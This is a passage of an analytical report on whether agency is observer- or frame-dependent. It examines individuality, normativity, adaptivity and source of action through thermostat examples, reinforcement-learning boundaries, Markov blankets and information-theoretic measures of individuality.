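# Whether agency can be defined without reference to an observer

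## The question and the four features of agency

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal by its own actions, and a system with this capacity is an agent. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all rely on the idea. Humans are clearly agents, and so are most animals, but simpler things are harder to classify. A robot that carries boxes across a warehouse seems to be an agent of some sort, a rock rolling down a hill does not, and a household thermostat is a borderline case. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the puzzle of finding a principle that decides such cases.

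The thermostat is a good running example because everyone can see how it works. It has a thermometer, a dial that someone has set to 20 degrees, and a switch that turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If two people know all this and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, they can't be disagreeing because one of them doesn't understand the mechanism.

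People disagree about the thermostat. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, was willing to describe it as turning off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. He called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. He recognised that the stance is easy to apply. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. If that is enough to qualify, he wrote, "anything at all is" an intentional system. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, since modern ones run algorithms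 that predict and correct the temperature. They add that most people would balk at this, and they do too, since in their view a thermostat only reacts.

Is there a fact about the thermostat that settles whether it is an agent, or does the answer depend on choices someone has to make before asking? This question is hard to answer while "agency" is treated as a single idea, and most work on it begins by breaking the idea into parts.

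### Three conditions and five cases

Both sides of the dispute use the breakdown in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which started from existing definitions, of which 1990s robotics had produced many. In their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, a definition that a thermostat easily meets. Pattie Maes required a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. Randall Beer required an embodied system that pursues internal or external goals by its own actions. After an extensive review, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required a system to act in pursuit of "its own agenda". A thermostat may not meet this definition, since the agenda of keeping the room at 20 degrees arguably belongs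 to the householder.

Barandiaran and colleagues objected that most of these definitions rely on words like "perception", "action" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. They looked for what the definitions had in common and arrived at a description they hoped nobody would dispute: agency involves, at least, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment. They then derived three conditions from that description.

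Individuality requires a boundary between the system and its environment. Source of action, also called interactional asymmetry, requires that the system originate its actions and not merely be moved. The system doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird is still acting even though the wind does nearly all the work. It only has to alter, at least sometimes, the terms of its interaction with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not. Normativity requires that the system have goals or norms (used here as synonyms) by which its behaviour can succeed or fail. An animal looking for food can fail to find it, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

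To show how the conditions work together, they ran five cases through them.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does it generate the norm? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No: only the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, membrane included | No: the process runs by physics alone | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
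| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: the movement comes from the person's own body | No: the movement answers to no norm of the person's | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within livable limits | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes: the swimming serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

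The tremor and kitten rows show two different ways an interaction can fall short of agency. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and the shaking gets its energy and rhythm from that person's own body, but it isn't directed at anything, so it isn't something the person does. The warming satisfies a norm for the kitten, but the mother is the one acting. The cell has the same pattern of answers as the kitten, though no second animal is involved. Water crosses its membrane, perhaps to its benefit, but the cell does nothing to cause this. These verdicts apply to particular interactions, not permanently to the creature. The same person is an agent when reaching for a glass, and so is the kitten when it crawls toward its mother.

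The gas is a less informative example than the others. It is the only case without individuality, but it also fails the other two conditions, so the table contains nothing that individuality alone excludes. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that no such case is possible, because they treat individuality as a precondition: without an individual, there is nothing for a norm or an action to belong to. That is reasonable, but it makes their account depend heavily on drawing the boundary correctly, since a mistake there affects everything else.

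The normativity column is also inconsistent. Its heading is about whether the system generates the norm, but the answer for osmosis is yes only if the process benefits the cell, which is a different criterion. A bacterium that swims toward a harmful chemical has a norm even though it is failing to meet it, and the possibility of failure was supposed to be the mark of normativity. The column is best read as showing whether a norm of the system's own applies to the interaction.

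The thermostat is not among the five, but the same features can be checked for it. A factory assembled it and it does nothing to hold its parts together, so it is not an individual in the sense that the cell is. It does alter its interaction with the room by switching the boiler on and off, which looks at least a little like a source of action. But its norm came from whoever turned the dial, and Barandiaran and colleagues state that systems which satisfy only norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency. On their account, the thermostat is not an agent.

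They also hold that the three conditions together are sufficient, because they find it very difficult to conceive of something that meets all three and is not an agent. They openly base this appeal to intuition on common usage. They also wanted to describe the kind of organisation that could produce all three features by itself, and they found it in systems that maintain themselves. A living cell is the simplest clear example.

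### From three conditions to four

Abel and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, approach agency from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They adopt the 2009 account but count four features instead of three. In the original account, having a norm and adjusting one's behaviour in light of it form a single feature. Abel and colleagues split this feature in two. Normativity requires that the system has goals or norms, and adaptivity requires that it changes its behaviour in response to experience in a way that bears on the goal.

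A broken thermostat shows why the split is useful. Suppose it sends the instruction "20 degrees" whatever the thermometer reads. Abel and colleagues point out that one can still describe it as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. If that description is acceptable, the broken thermostat has normativity even though it doesn't respond to its input. A wind chime, by contrast, responds to every gust, but it is hard to say what goal it has.

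Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) and Abel and colleagues (2025) use the same headings for conditions of different strength, and some of their disagreement may come from this. Barandiaran and colleagues call a change adaptive only if it helps to maintain the processes that make up the system. Abel and colleagues use adaptivity to mean whether, and how far, a system's inputs influence its outputs, and they don't mention survival. The other features differ in a similar way. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own identity and generate its own norms, while Abel and colleagues require only that it have a boundary and that norms be present.

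Other researchers describe agency differently. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) treat agency as one property of living things alongside autonomy, goal-directedness and open-endedness, rather than as a term for all four. In their account, an organism has agency when it anticipates what is coming and adjusts its interactions with the environment accordingly. Kagan and colleagues collect further candidate features from the literature, including a first-person perspective, a sense of owning one's decisions and the ability to model one's own activity. Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold whichever list of features is adopted. They don't prove this, though it is hard to imagine a list that includes neither a boundary nor a goal.

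Philosophers have mostly started with human beings acting on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". On the usual theory of how this works, your desires, beliefs and intentions cause the movement in the right way. This theory works well for people but badly for almost everything else. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry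 on action gives examples of behavior that the theory leaves out, such as a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, or an infant reaching for a toy. All of them behave with a purpose, but it is doubtful that any of them reasons from premises to a conclusion about what to do. The four features are an attempt to start with these simpler kinds of agency. They don't refer to beliefs or reasons, so one can ask whether a bacterium or a thermostat is an agent without first deciding whether it has a mind.

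### Two theses

Abel and colleagues claim that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, their term for a set of commitments that one must make before testing for the four features. Each feature has one commitment, and each commitment allows more than one choice about the thermostat.

| Feature | What the frame has to supply | Two choices for the thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
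| Individuality | A boundary between inside and outside | The box on the wall, or the box together with the boiler |
| Source of action | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its action | The thermometer reading and the switch alone, or also the hand that set the dial |
| Normativity | A principle for telling meaningful pursuit of a goal from the trivial kind | Any goal that fits the behaviour, or only a goal that helps to predict it |
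| Adaptivity | A class of changes in behaviour that count as adaptation | Any change in output, or only a change in the rule that links reading to output |

Under the lenient option in the last two rows, the working thermostat has a goal and adapts. If adapting requires the rule itself to change, the same thermostat does not adapt and so isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues argue that each feature is relative in this way and conclude that agency, which combines all four, is relative too. This report considers whether that conclusion follows after it has examined the four features. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work.

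Barandiaran and colleagues hold the opposite view, that an agent defines itself. They accept that an observer can group any objects into a system, such as a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp into a "workplace", but nothing in those objects holds the system together or separates it from the rest of the office. They argue that an agent can't be a system of this sort. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw its own boundary, and so on without end. Some system must therefore draw its own boundary, and they take living things to be the clear case. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", while people merely accord an identity to an artefact. They likewise argue that an observer who judges a system's behaviour by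 the observer's own standards has not yet found a norm that belongs to the system.

### What "depends on an observer" can mean

The two theses may only seem to contradict each other, because "depends on an observer" can mean three very different things. Agency might depend on what the word "agent" means, on how someone has chosen to describe the system, or on what that person wants, knows or cares about.

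Whether something counts as an agent depends on what "agency" means, but this is not a problem for defining agency without reference to an observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a very broad sense of "agency" in which any two things that affect each other count as agents, and a much narrower one that covers only intentional action. A thermostat is an agent in the broad sense and, unless it has intentions, not in the narrow one. Switching between the two senses reveals nothing new about the thermostat. Every word depends on its speakers for its meaning, yet few people conclude that whether something is a mountain depends on who is observing it.

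A more interesting possibility is that agency depends on how a system is described. To say anything exact about a system, one has to decide where it ends, which variables to track and over what period. The verdict may vary with those decisions, but two people who make the same decisions will reach the same verdict, whatever they feel about the system. Similarly, a passenger sitting in a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a formal treatment of agents, explicitly defines an agent relative to a choice of what counts as outside the system, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look for the effects of an action, and what policy maintains the objects. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect",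 since the choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matched choices.

Dependence on interests, knowledge or attitudes would be more serious. Two people could agree on everything about the thermostat, including its boundary and variables, and it would still be an agent only for the one who finds it useful to talk that way. Many readers have taken Dennett to hold a view of this kind. He noticed that people without much mechanical aptitude find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting things, while an engineer doesn't need to. But he called it intolerable that a thing could therefore be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. That puts him closer to dependence on description than his reputation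 suggests.

Abel and colleagues' term "reference frame" suggests dependence on description, and a verdict that can change when the frame changes is *frame-dependent*. *Observer-dependent* is better kept for the stronger claim that the verdict depends on an observer's interests, knowledge and attitudes. The two are easy to confuse. Kagan and colleagues object, in a footnote, that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective instead of a property of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. This is a good objection to observer-dependence, but it needs more argument against frame-dependence, because speed is relative to a frame and physicists still measure it. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and Abel and colleagues have not yet provided a counterpart for agency. They also call the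 commitments in a frame arbitrary, which makes the objection understandable. And deciding what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal can look more like settling the meaning of a word than like picking variables, so it is not obvious that all four commitments are of the same kind.

In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014), who works in the same tradition as Barandiaran and colleagues, accepts that observers' interests, skills and surroundings affect what they select to report, and that there will rarely be one complete description of what a person is doing. He argues that attributing agency is still neither arbitrary nor a mere convenience, because the many norms at work in a situation limit how one can sensibly describe it. His case is strongest for people, whose customs and institutions supply many such norms. It is less clear what would limit descriptions of a thermostat.

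### A test for a finished definition

Barandiaran and colleagues end their paper by describing an ideal definition of agency. A researcher could apply it to a physical system, or to a mathematical model whose variables and parameters don't indicate what they stand for. The researcher should then be able, almost automatically and without further interpretation, to separate the system from its environment, say what norms it must satisfy, and determine whether it is operating as an agent.

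A stripped-down thermostat shows how demanding this is. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(u - x) + by, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } x < c, \text{ and } y = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

When the variables are labelled, $x$ is the temperature of the room, $y$ records whether the boiler is running, $u$ is the temperature outdoors and $c$ is the setting on the dial. The rate at which heat leaks out is $a > 0$, and the strength of the boiler is $b > 0$. On a cold day, with a strong enough boiler, $x$ moves to $c$ and stays there. If the boiler breaks down, so that $y$ is always 0, $x$ drifts to $u$ and stays there.

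Without the labels, $x$ can still move toward either of two numbers, $c$ and $u$. A householder would call one the goal and the other the weather, but we can't tell which is which from the letters alone. The two do differ in that $c$ acts through a switch that compares it with $x$, and $u$ does not. A finished definition would have to settle whether this difference is enough to make $c$ a norm, and whose norm it would be. It would also have to settle whether the system is $y$ alone, with $x$ as its environment, or both together.

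Barandiaran and colleagues do not claim to have passed their own test. They concede, for example, that a modeller often has to choose whether to treat something as a change in the terms of an interaction or as an ordinary exchange between variables. Their condition on the source of action relies on that distinction.

A definition that passed this test would not be observer-dependent in the strong sense, because once the labels are removed, the interests and attitudes of whoever applies it cannot affect the result. It could still depend on whoever wrote the model, who chose to track the temperature of the room and not the motion of each molecule in it. A definition could therefore pass on every model it is given and still give different results for two good models of the same thermostat. The following sections apply the test to each of the four features in turn, beginning with the boundary.

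## Individuality: where a system ends and its environment begins

Anyone who asks whether a thermostat acts, or has a goal, must first say what they mean by the thermostat. People may draw its boundary differently depending on the job they are doing. An electrician replacing it means the box on the wall. An engineer who wants to know why the house overshoots 20 degrees every morning means the box, the boiler and the pipes, because the extra heat comes from water that is still hot when the boiler switches off.

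### Many boundaries work

The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person with a stick. As Abel and colleagues retell it, whether the stick counts as part of what the person acts and observes with depends on the activity. Someone who crosses a dark room by tapping the floor with the stick feels the floor at its far end, while someone who runs a hand along the stick to check for cracks feels the stick itself. According to Abel and colleagues, the reinforcement learning researcher Anna Harutyunyan noted in the essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020) that one could plausibly draw the boundary around the person with the stick or without it.

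*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that an agent's boundary need not be its skin, and that technology can move it. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between an agent's actions and its observations can also shift as the agent gains control and understanding of the environment.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning treats agent and environment alike, although the standard diagram, with a box for each, seems to settle where one ends and the other begins. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that uses the history so far to give probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The thermostat receives temperatures and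 sends out "on" or "off", and the house does the reverse. By this definition, one could just as well call the house the agent and the thermostat its environment.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent, which makes the boundary between them hard to study in general. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes that even in the code, it may be unclear which lines are the agent and which are the environment if the programmer has written everything as a single series of instructions.

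### What changes when the line moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where one draws the boundary between agent and environment affects several of the basic quantities in reinforcement learning. The paper opens with a program that learns to play a video game from the screen, shrinking each picture before a neural network evaluates it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, in which case the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, which then receives full-size ones. The program runs exactly the same way under either description.

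Two of these quantities are the optimal policy and the Bellman error. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives a system's output for each history of inputs, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the optimal policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

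$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, discounts later rewards. A learning program doesn't know $Q^*$ and has to work with an estimate. The Bellman error is the size of the gap between the two sides of the equation when one puts the estimate in place of $Q^*$.

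Jiang's smallest example has one action and lasts one step, so $\gamma = 0$ and only the immediate reward counts. It starts in one of two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the program estimates a value of 0.5 for both. If the agent's input includes which situation it is in, the true values are 1 and 0, so the estimate is always off by 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. If the input leaves this out, the agent has only one state, with a true value of 0.5, and the error is zero, even though the program, its data and its estimate are the same. The program's average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions, but a standard theorem, whose guarantee is weaker for worse estimates, guarantees an average of 0.5 under the second and only −0.5 under the first.

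The optimal policy can change too. Jiang constructs a task that ends in one of two states, each of which rewards a different action. An agent that can tell the states apart always picks the rewarded action, so its earlier choices make no difference. An agent that can't tell them apart should use its earlier choices to make one of the states more likely, and then choose the action that state rewards. A program that can't tell the states apart could learn nothing useful by imitating an agent that can. In the most extreme case, one can include the results of all future coin tosses in the environment's starting state. Everything that follows is then deterministic, and the optimal agent for that boundary knows every toss in advance.

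Abel and colleagues cite Proposition 10 of Jiang's paper to show that the optimal policy and the Bellman error depend on the boundary. Jiang says this in the discussion, but the proposition itself is about what researchers can learn from data. They often assume that $Q^*$ is among the functions their program can choose from, an assumption called realizability. Proposition 10 states that, for some finite set of functions $F$ and some margin of error $\epsilon$, checking this assumption can be hardly better than guessing. For any sample size $n$ and any $\delta > 0$, there is a source of data from which no algorithm, given $n$ samples, can determine whether $F$ contains $Q^*$, up to an error of $\epsilon$, with a probability of $1/2 + \delta$ or more.

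In the proof, $F$ contains only the constant function 1/2. The data come from one of two sources, with equal probability. One source labels each input 0 or 1 by coin toss, so 1/2 is the best possible prediction. The other has a hidden rule that fixes the label of every input, so 1/2 is always off by 1/2. Telling them apart requires seeing the same input at least twice and checking whether its label changed. If there are enough possible inputs, a sample of size $n$ almost never repeats one, so the two sources look the same.

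A researcher with a simulator could get around this by returning to the same state and trying again. But what counts as the same state depends on where the system ends. Restoring the computer's entire memory also restores its random number generator, so the next "random" event is the same. Replaying the same screens and button presses does not restore the generator, so the next event may be different.

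Some properties of a learning program do not depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. One can find the average reward of a fixed policy by running the program many times, without deciding where the agent ends. Jiang also derives a guarantee for a standard learning algorithm that is the same for every choice of boundary, and in the small example it gives the correct value, 0.5.

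It also doesn't show that all boundaries are equally good. A person with a stick has a longer reach than a person without one, but these are just two different systems. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality may differ from the other three features, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about. Someone who thinks that agents have boundaries of their own can accept all of Jiang's results and still ask which boundary is right. Several researchers have tried to answer this by calculation.

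### Markov blankets

Events outside a cell affect its interior only by way of the membrane. Someone who knew everything about the membrane would therefore learn nothing more about the interior by examining the surroundings. A set of variables that screens off inside from outside in this way is a Markov blanket, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the cell membrane as an intuitive example. If $\mu$ stands for the internal variables, $\eta$ for the external ones and $b$ for the blanket, the condition is

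$$P(\eta, \mu \mid b) = P(\eta \mid b)\,P(\mu \mid b).$$

The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket. The blanket usually has a sensory part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. For the box on the wall, these could be the thermometer reading and the switch.

The Markov blanket is central to the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston about how things persist. Supporters of the theory often treat a blanket as the boundary that makes something a thing. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticised this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to them, reports their view that the literature conflates two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a scientist's model that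 helps the scientist draw inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only the first use. Getting from a Pearl blanket to a real boundary requires further assumptions, and the formalism alone does not single out one boundary between an agent and its environment.

A row of five beads joined by springs shows why. Suppose that each bead jiggles at a constant temperature, and that only its neighbours and a weak spring of its own pull on it. Once you know where the third bead is, knowing the positions of the first two doesn't help you predict those of the last two, so the third bead is a Markov blanket. But the second and fourth beads are blankets too, and nothing in the row suggests that it is divided at all three places. You can also describe the row by its patterns of vibration, each of which involves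 the beads at both ends. These patterns are independent of one another, so any group of them is separate from the rest without a blanket. Changing the variables in this way removes the boundaries without changing how the beads move.

*The empire strikes back* responds that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for random processes that unfold in time. This may answer the charge of confusing two concepts, but it doesn't help with the beads, which are already a process in time and still have too many blankets. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) sets aside the literal reading, on which the blanket is the boundary, and defends a more modest realist one, on which the blanket usefully approximates a real boundary. That is plausible for a cell, but we then need some other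 reason to believe the boundary exists, and for a cell that reason is the membrane.

Blankets are also hard to find in practice. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), most methods look for an approximate blanket in a system's long-run distribution of states, and this kind "is rarely realized, even in systems that have actual blanket structure". One reason is that the inside and the outside may both still be affected by what happened at the boundary an hour ago, so they remain correlated even given the boundary's current state. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) avoids this problem by stating the condition for entire paths through time instead of momentary states. The 2025 method also allows the boundary to move. Both changes help, but a researcher still has to decide which variables to record.

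The unlabelled thermostat model from the previous section has only two variables, $x$ and $y$. The blanket condition involves three groups of variables, so at least one group must be empty. If the blanket is empty, the condition requires $x$ and $y$ to be independent, which they are not, since each affects the other. If the inside or the outside is empty, the condition holds automatically. So $y$ alone meets the condition, as a system consisting only of a blanket, and so do both variables together, as a system with nothing outside it. The condition gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone could add variables for the thermometer or the walls, but then the answer would depend on what they added.

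### Information about one's own future

Another approach is to look for things that last. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) set out to identify individuals by an automatic procedure. They imagined visitors to another planet picking out its living things while assuming as little as possible about what life there is like. A revised version, published under the same title in 2020, proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. An individual need not have a membrane or be in one piece, so an ant colony could qualify.

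The measures come from Claude Shannon's theory of information. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable $S$ is $H(S) = -\sum_i P(s_i)\log_2 P(s_i)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information $I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $R$. Let $S_n$ be the state of a candidate system at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of its environment. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities.

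| Measure | Definition | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organismal individuality | $I(S_{n+1}; S_n)$ | How well the system's present predicts its own next state |
| Colonial individuality | $I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n)$ | How much the system's present adds for someone who already knows the environment |
| Environmental determination | $I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$ | How much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system |

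The organismal score and environmental determination add up to all the information the present provides about the system's next state. A system with a high organismal score and little environmental determination is a good candidate for an individual.

An example shows how these scores depend on the choice of variables. Two bits, A and B, start out independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At every step they swap values. The next value of A is therefore the present value of B, which is independent of A, so A carries 0 bits of information about its own next value, and likewise for B. Let U be 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ (U = A xor B). Swapping the bits doesn't affect whether they are equal, so U never changes and carries 1 bit of information about its own next value.

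Someone who knows A and U can work out B, so A and U describe the situation as completely as A and B do, but the scores are different.

| System | Environment | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | U | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second row is the most surprising, because A's colonial score rises from 0 to 1 even though the system is still A and only the description of its surroundings has changed. B is enough to predict A's next value, but if you know only whether the two bits are equal, you also need A's present value. The score for the whole is 2 bits under either description, but how the whole divides into parts depends on the choice of variables.

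The measures don't take location into account, so they give no reason to dismiss U as artificial even if A and B are switches in two different rooms and U is nowhere in particular. Krakauer and colleagues specifically want to allow for individuals that are spread out. If one looks at the system only at every second step, each bit has returned to its original place, so A carries a full bit of information about its own future, whatever its location. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the time scale matters and that they have not explained how to find the best variables, but they hope that the procedure itself will show which choices are good.

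In this example it can. A computer could score all 16 ways to compute a single bit from A and B, and pick U regardless of who was watching. U and its opposite score 1 bit, the next best (such as "both bits are 1") score about 0.81, and A and B score 0. So the dependence on variables doesn't make the result a matter of taste. However, the search needs a fixed time step, a set of starting probabilities and a limit of one bit. Also, U's value never changes, so it is strange to call U an individual and even stranger to call it an agent.

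The limit on size matters in general because Krakauer and colleagues prove that the organismal and colonial scores never fall when one moves a variable from the environment into the system. A search for the highest score can always end with the whole world as the individual. They conclude that their measures can't locate precise boundaries without a further rule that penalises large systems, and they don't supply one. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n - 2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment, so even a search over 20 variables has more than a million candidates.

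Researchers who apply the idea have to fill these gaps. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* looks for groups of species that predict their own future better than any part of the group does, and that become less predictable if anything is added. Adding to a group never lowers the organismal score defined above, so this criterion needs a different measure or a penalty. The study also represents a group's environment by one number, the total population of all the other species. This is practical, but the table of bits shows that how the environment is described can change the result.

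*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) replaces Shannon's measures, which average over many possible histories, with the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. It starts from the problem of copies. Two exact copies of an object have the same content, so no measure of that content can show that there are two objects. The paper proposes disturbing the system and comparing the effects, and applies this method to cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells with no built-in boundaries. The number of individuals still varies with a parameter, and the paper treats a split as stronger evidence of individuality if it persists over a wider range of settings. This is a sensible way to reduce arbitrariness, because a boundary that appears at nearly every setting depends little on who picked the setting.

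### Who draws the observer's boundary?

Someone must choose what to measure before any of these calculations can find a boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues would still deny that an observer must draw every boundary. By their regress argument, each observer would then need another to draw its own boundary, so at least one agent must have a boundary that no observer drew. The argument assumes that whoever draws a boundary is an agent.

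The argument develops Jonas's contrast between organisms and artefacts. The parts of a clock hold together mechanically, but Barandiaran and colleagues think that what belongs to it "as a clock" is unclear until someone has a use for it, such as telling the time. Jonas held that people can give a thing such an identity only if they have lasting memories and traditions. The clock's identity therefore depends on the identity of people, which can't be given to them in the same way.

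Even if the regress argument works, it proves only that *some* agent has a boundary of its own. A householder with such a boundary could draw one around the thermostat, and the regress would stop with the householder. Ruling out the thermostat as an agent requires a separate premise, that every agent must define its own identity, which the regress does not establish.

The argument is meant to refute the idea that a boundary exists only if an observer has drawn it, which is also a stronger claim than frame-dependence. Frame-dependence concerns what one has to specify in order to call something an individual, not how boundaries come into existence. A mapmaker, for example, chooses to draw a contour line at 200 metres rather than 210, but the ground was already that high before anyone mapped it. Similarly, each division of the two-bit system has its score whether or not anyone works it out.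 If individuality is relative to a boundary in this sense, it doesn't require a first observer, and the regress never starts. The regress is a better argument against observer-dependence. If a thing were an individual only because someone found it useful to treat it as one, there would have to be someone to find it useful.

One could also deny that whatever draws a boundary must be an agent, because a procedure can draw one. A computer can take a table of measurements, score every way of dividing them into system and environment, and print the best one with no one present. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standards the program is not an agent, since it neither maintains itself nor generates its own norms, so the regress ends after one step. They could object that people wrote the program and chose the measurements. But that is a fact about the program's history, and they allow in a footnote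 that an agent's evolution and development may depend heavily on other agents, although its identity is its own. If an agent can depend on others in this way and still be an agent, it is hard to see why the program's dependence on people would mean that an agent must be present each time it runs.

So the regress argument does not show that agents must draw their own boundaries. But a procedure that gives an answer may not give the right one. With suitable variables and a suitable rule, a program could pick out a desk, a lamp and a pen as readily as a bacterium. We still need a reason to prefer one boundary to the others. The bacterium has one that does not depend on anyone's interests, because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which the desk and the lamp do not do. A boundary that a system produces by maintaining itself is therefore the best candidate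 for one that no observer has to supply, provided we can define self-maintenance without first deciding where the system ends.

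## Source of action: when a system acts and when it is merely moved

A boundary separates what happens inside a system from what happens outside it, but it doesn't show on which side an event began. A thermostat's switch closes because the room has cooled, and the room warms up because the switch has closed. An explanation could start with either the room or the switch, so we need a reason to start with the switch before we can call the thermostat the source of its action.

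### Energy and influence

The simplest reason to say that a system acts, rather than is moved, would be that it supplies the energy for what it does. Abel and colleagues rely on something like this when they contrast a wall with a bird. When a wrecking ball knocks a wall down, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird that flaps its wings does the work itself. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a more developed version, from Stuart Kauffman and others, in which an agent captures energy and channels it into processes that it reuses to keep itself going. On this view, a cell acts when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has flowed in.

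A gliding bird is a counterexample to the criterion that the source of an action is whatever supplies its energy. The wind carries the bird, which reaches its target by moving its wings slightly. These movements seem to cause the flight, but not because of the energy that goes into them. A thermostat is a more extreme case. It uses almost no energy while the boiler burns all the gas, so by this criterion the boiler is a better candidate for the source than the thermostat that controls it.

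A second proposal identifies the source of action by influence instead of energy. Statistical methods can estimate how well changes in one system predict later changes in another. If changes inside the bird regularly come before changes in its path, and not the other way round, the bird is the source. This gives the right answer for gliding, but Barandiaran and colleagues raise two problems. The methods typically assume that the statistical pattern stays the same over time and that the relationships are close to linear, which is often false of living things. They also have trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls. Only the dive is an action, but gravity, air resistance and wind dominate both descents after the first split second. In practice, detecting the difference would require a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

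A large enough sample would solve that problem, but not the more basic one that something can precede an event and reliably predict it without being its source. A falling barometer, for example, reliably predicts a storm but does not help cause it.

### Changing the terms of the interaction

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the source of action by modulation, in which the agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. They describe this as a weaker notion than causation but a less problematic one, and they express it in three equations:

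$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

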